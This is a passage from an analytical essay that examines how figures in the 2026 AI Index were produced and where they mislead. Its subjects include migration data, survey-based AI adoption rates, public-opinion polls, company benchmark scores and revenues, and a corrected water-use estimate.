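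The numbers of people are also small. Zeki's chart uses a 12-month average, and every 2025 value on it is a multiple of one-twelfth, so the figures are almost certainly people per month. A US gain of 26 a month is 312 people a year, compared with a pool of more than 220,000. India had the largest loss, at about 203 people.

The 2025 net flows of all 21 countries add up to a gain of four people. Zeki's migration data therefore probably cover little besides moves among these countries, since flows that included the rest of the world would be unlikely to balance so closely. If so, the data leave out people who moved to the United States from China or any other country outside the group.

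Zeki's treatment of out-of-date profiles could exaggerate the final drop. When someone's career record has a gap between the last update and 2025, Zeki assumes that the person still lives in the last known place. A researcher who moved from Toronto to Boston in September 2025 and hasn't updated her profile still counts as a resident of Canada. Zeki adopted this rule to keep people from dropping out of the data between jobs. The rule is reasonable for counting how many live in each country, but in migration figures it counts people whose moves are unreported as having stayed. The 12-month average smooths out monthly jumps but can't correct for unrecorded moves.

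The newest year would then look too low, as it does for notable models. If 40% of movers update their profiles by the time Zeki collects its data and 95% a year later, a steady number of arrivals would appear to fall by 58%. Some recent departures would be missing too, so net flows would shrink towards zero in most countries. That fits the 2025 data, in which Italy and Japan both have a net flow of exactly zero, but small numbers could produce the same result by chance.

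Late updates are unlikely to explain the whole drop. For them to produce an 80% fall on their own, about four-fifths of the newest moves would have to be missing from the data. If the percentages do refer to net flow, it had already fallen by 60% between 2022 and 2024, and most people who moved in that period have had time to update their profiles. A real decline seems likely, but its size in the last year is very uncertain. Zeki's revised figure for 2025, which will include another year of updates, should give a much better estimate.

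## Figures taken from surveys, companies and published estimates

Surveys avoid the delays of databases such as Epoch AI's, but their results depend on who answers and how they understand the question. The AI Index's best-known survey figure comes from McKinsey's yearly survey, in which 88% of organisations reported using AI. Stanford HAI cautions that such results are self-reported and "directional rather than comprehensive".

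### Use by organisations

McKinsey ran the survey online from 25 June to 29 July 2025. IDM's *McKinsey*, a summary in the trade press, gives the sample as 1,993 people in 105 countries, 38% of them at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world GDP so that a country with many respondents doesn't dominate the total, but this doesn't correct for having too many large companies in the sample. The weighting also made almost no difference to the headline figure, because 1,753 of the 1,993 respondents (88.0%) reported regular use before weighting.

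A "yes" means that one person believes their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or IT. A bank whose marketing team drafts copy with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that has rebuilt its operations around AI. In *The state of AI in 2025*, Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) also asked the people who said yes how far their organisations had got. Of these, 32% chose "experimenting" (any use or early testing), 30% piloting, 31% scaling and 7% fully scaled. So only about a third of all respondents said their organisations had got beyond pilots.

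The rise from 78% in 2024 to 88% in 2025 also coincides with a change of definition. Until 2024 McKinsey counted organisations that had "adopted" AI in at least one function, and in 2025 switched to "regular use". The new wording sounds stricter, but it could also let in companies where staff use ChatGPT every day and management has not adopted AI. I don't think the published results show which effect was larger.

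#### Why official figures are so much lower

Government statisticians get far lower figures than McKinsey. For 2025, Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of businesses with at least ten employees used AI. The US Census Bureau's figure was about 10% for most of the year. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and its figure was much closer to McKinsey's.

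| Survey | Whom it covers | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, European respondents | People at organisations of any size | 91% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in four rich countries | About 70% |
| Eurostat, large businesses | EU businesses with 250 or more employees | 55% |
| Eurostat, all businesses | EU businesses with ten or more employees | 20% |
| US Census Bureau | US businesses with employees, including very small ones | About 10%, then about 18% after a change of wording |

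Company size matters a great deal because official surveys count each business once, and most businesses are small. McKinsey's European figure and Eurostat's differ by 71 percentage points. Counting only Eurostat's large businesses narrows the gap by 35 points, so size explains at most about half of it.

Much of the rest is probably due to who answers the survey. Among McKinsey's respondents at companies with less than $100 million in revenue, only 9% reported no AI use. Some of these companies have hundreds of employees, but people at small companies who take a consultancy's AI survey still seem likely to be unusually interested in AI. The next survey also suggests this. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 1,490 of the 1,719 participants answered a question put only to respondents who use AI in their own jobs. The note on methods doesn't explain how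 McKinsey recruits participants or how many people decline.

Changing a question's wording can also change survey results substantially. Late in 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI used "in producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function, and its figure for AI use rose from about 10% to about 18%. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 67% of respondents whose organisations used AI in marketing and sales said it had increased revenue there, a figure that the AI Index reprints. That year, McKinsey asked about individual uses of AI and combined the answers. In 2026 it asked about the function as a whole, and 37% reported an increase. Some of that drop could be real, but a fall of 30 points in a year, while use was still growing, is hard to explain without the new question.

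No published data precisely separate the effects of recruitment and wording. I think 88% is plausible for the large companies McKinsey tends to reach but far too high for businesses in general.

The same survey produced the Index's finding that a third of organisations expected AI to shrink their workforce over the following year. Tinkoff and colleagues have since checked this expectation and found that 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected a reduction, and 14% reported one a year later. The newest adoption figure is 89%.

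### Use by people

One of the 2026 edition's top takeaways gives generative AI's "population adoption" as 53%, then adds that the United States ranks 24th at 28.3%. The 53% can't be a world average on the same measure as the US figure, because only the United Arab Emirates and Singapore are above 53% in that ranking, and third-placed Norway is at 46.4%. A reader who sees only the takeaway could easily conclude that Americans are far behind the world average.

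Both numbers describe the United States. The 53% comes from a tracker that the Index credits to Harvard's Project on Workforce. Its data come from the Real-Time Population Survey, in which researchers ask Americans aged 18 to 64 whether they use generative AI. The 28.3% comes from Microsoft's AI Economy Institute. Stanford HAI calls Microsoft's figures "survey-based", but Microsoft estimates them from anonymised records of how people use its products, then adjusts for differences between countries in devices and internet access.

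The chapter also gives a third US figure, 56% of "adults" by early 2026, which it equates with 115 million users. That implies a population of about 205 million, roughly the number of Americans aged 18 to 64. The figure therefore seems to leave out older people, who tend to use AI less.

I would trust the survey more for the level of use in the United States, since Microsoft has to infer what people do on other companies' products. Microsoft's data are more useful for rough comparisons between countries, but the exact ranks mean little, as Denmark is 20th with 28.7%, only 0.4 points ahead of the United States. Stanford HAI places the United States in the lower half of the global ranking, but the chart contains only the top 30 countries.

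The claim that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet also needs some care. The Index counts from 1981 for computers, 1995 for the internet and 2022 for generative AI. Its US survey data on internet use begin only in 2001, so a comparison three years after each start date has to use figures from the International Telecommunication Union, which cover people of all ages. Including children and pensioners lowers the internet's rate. The conclusion probably still holds, though ChatGPT had the advantage of running on devices that people already owned.

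### Public opinion

Ipsos conducts its AI surveys mainly through online panels, whose members have signed up to answer questions. In rich countries, where nearly everyone is online, Ipsos can weight a panel to resemble the adult population fairly well. In Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa and several other countries, it warns that its respondents are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. Weighting by age and sex can't make up for the absence of people who never go online.

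This matters for the finding that trust in governments to regulate AI is highest in Southeast Asia, with 76% in Indonesia and 70% in Thailand. Poorer and rural people might answer differently. But panel coverage probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because Singapore, where internet access is nearly universal, has the highest figure (81%).

The "global" figure of 54% is a simple average of 30 countries, which readers can confirm by averaging the bars on Stanford HAI's chart. Singapore therefore counts as much as India. Weighting the results by population would give about 57%, with India alone making up some 40% of the total. The choice of weights makes little difference here, but neither figure represents the whole world, because the data exclude China and cover only one African country, South Africa.

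Even within one country, the result depends on the survey. Ipsos found that 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country it surveyed. A Pew Research Center survey from the same year found that 44% of Americans trust the United States to regulate AI effectively. People may well think a government is competent but not responsible, and the two organisations also recruit respondents differently. Quoting only the 31% makes American distrust look more certain than it is.

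Ipsos conducted another survey in the 2026 edition jointly with Google, which sells AI products and is reportedly one of the Index's supporting partners. It asked people to choose between advancing "science, medicine, and other fields" through AI innovation and protecting industries through regulation; 58% chose innovation and 41% chose regulation. The innovation option included some of AI innovation's most popular benefits, but the regulation option mentioned protecting only industries, not patients, children or workers. In a separate US survey on the following pages, 41% thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27% thought it would go too far.

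The joint survey is also the source of the claim that 52% of people feel some excitement about using AI for companionship. Half of them (26% of all respondents) were only "somewhat excited". Both results have some value, but anyone citing them should mention Google's involvement and give the survey's wording.

### Scores and revenues from companies

The Index takes companies' benchmark scores as accurate, which is risky. In a well-known case, OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%.

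OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model, probably with much more computing power per question, and the set of problems had also changed, so the score it announced could have been genuine. But customers could not buy a model that performed as well as OpenAI had announced. An accurate score can still mislead readers if the table leaves out which version the company tested and how much computing power it used.

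Copying scores also creates errors. The Index's chart of AIME 2025 mathematics competition results lists a score of 95.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from early 2024. Stanford HAI almost certainly meant a newer Gemini model.

The Index puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $25 billion and Anthropic's at $19 billion, using company statements and press reports that Epoch AI collected. Annualised revenue typically means a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For companies growing as fast as these two, it can be well above the revenue they actually earn in a year. If a company's monthly revenue grows steadily from $1 billion in January to $2 billion in December, it earns about $18 billion that year, but its annualised revenue in December is $24 billion.

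### Estimates and corrections

Some headline figures come from researchers' models, where one input can determine most of the result. The estimate that generative AI is worth $172 billion a year to US consumers comes from online experiments by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The researchers asked users how much money they would want to give up all generative AI tools for a month. The average was $125, which they multiplied by 115 million users and twelve months to get the total. Using the median of $11.40 instead would give about $16 billion.

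The average is the right choice for calculating a total, since people who value something highly add more to it. But most of the $172 billion must come from a minority who named large sums, and I would trust their answers least.

#### The water estimate

In April 2026, the AI Index reported that answering queries with OpenAI's GPT-4o might use more water in a year than 12 million people need for drinking. The later version of the report gives the figure as 1.2 million. The source is *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham et al., 2025), which estimates that between 1.33 and 1.58 billion litres of water evaporate a year and compares this to the drinking needs of "almost 1.2 million people".

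The first figure was therefore ten times too high. Stanford has given no cause that I know of, but a misplaced decimal point seems the most likely one. Dividing the water among 12 million people would have exposed the error, because it gives each person only 0.3 to 0.4 litres a day, which is too little to live on. Dividing it among 1.2 million gives each person 3 to 3.6 litres.

Even the corrected comparison can mislead, because drinking is a tiny part of the water people use. An American uses roughly 300 litres a day at home, so the same amount would cover the household use of only 12,000 to 14,000 Americans. The estimate also relies on assumptions about how many queries GPT-4o receives and how data centres cool their machines.

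Stanford corrected the number, but neither the revised takeaway nor Stanford's own article about the report, *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), notes the change. Both originally gave 12 million. The correction may have come quickly, since a summary by Business Data Solutions dated 30 April already has 1.2 million. Quartz's article on the report still gives 12 million, so a journalist who checks the old figure there will find it apparently confirmed.

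The replacement file, which also revised the model counts, corrected another takeaway. The April version put AI use in the United Arab Emirates at 54%, although the report's chart showed 64%. Lynch's article has the corrected water figure but still gives 54% for the Emirates.
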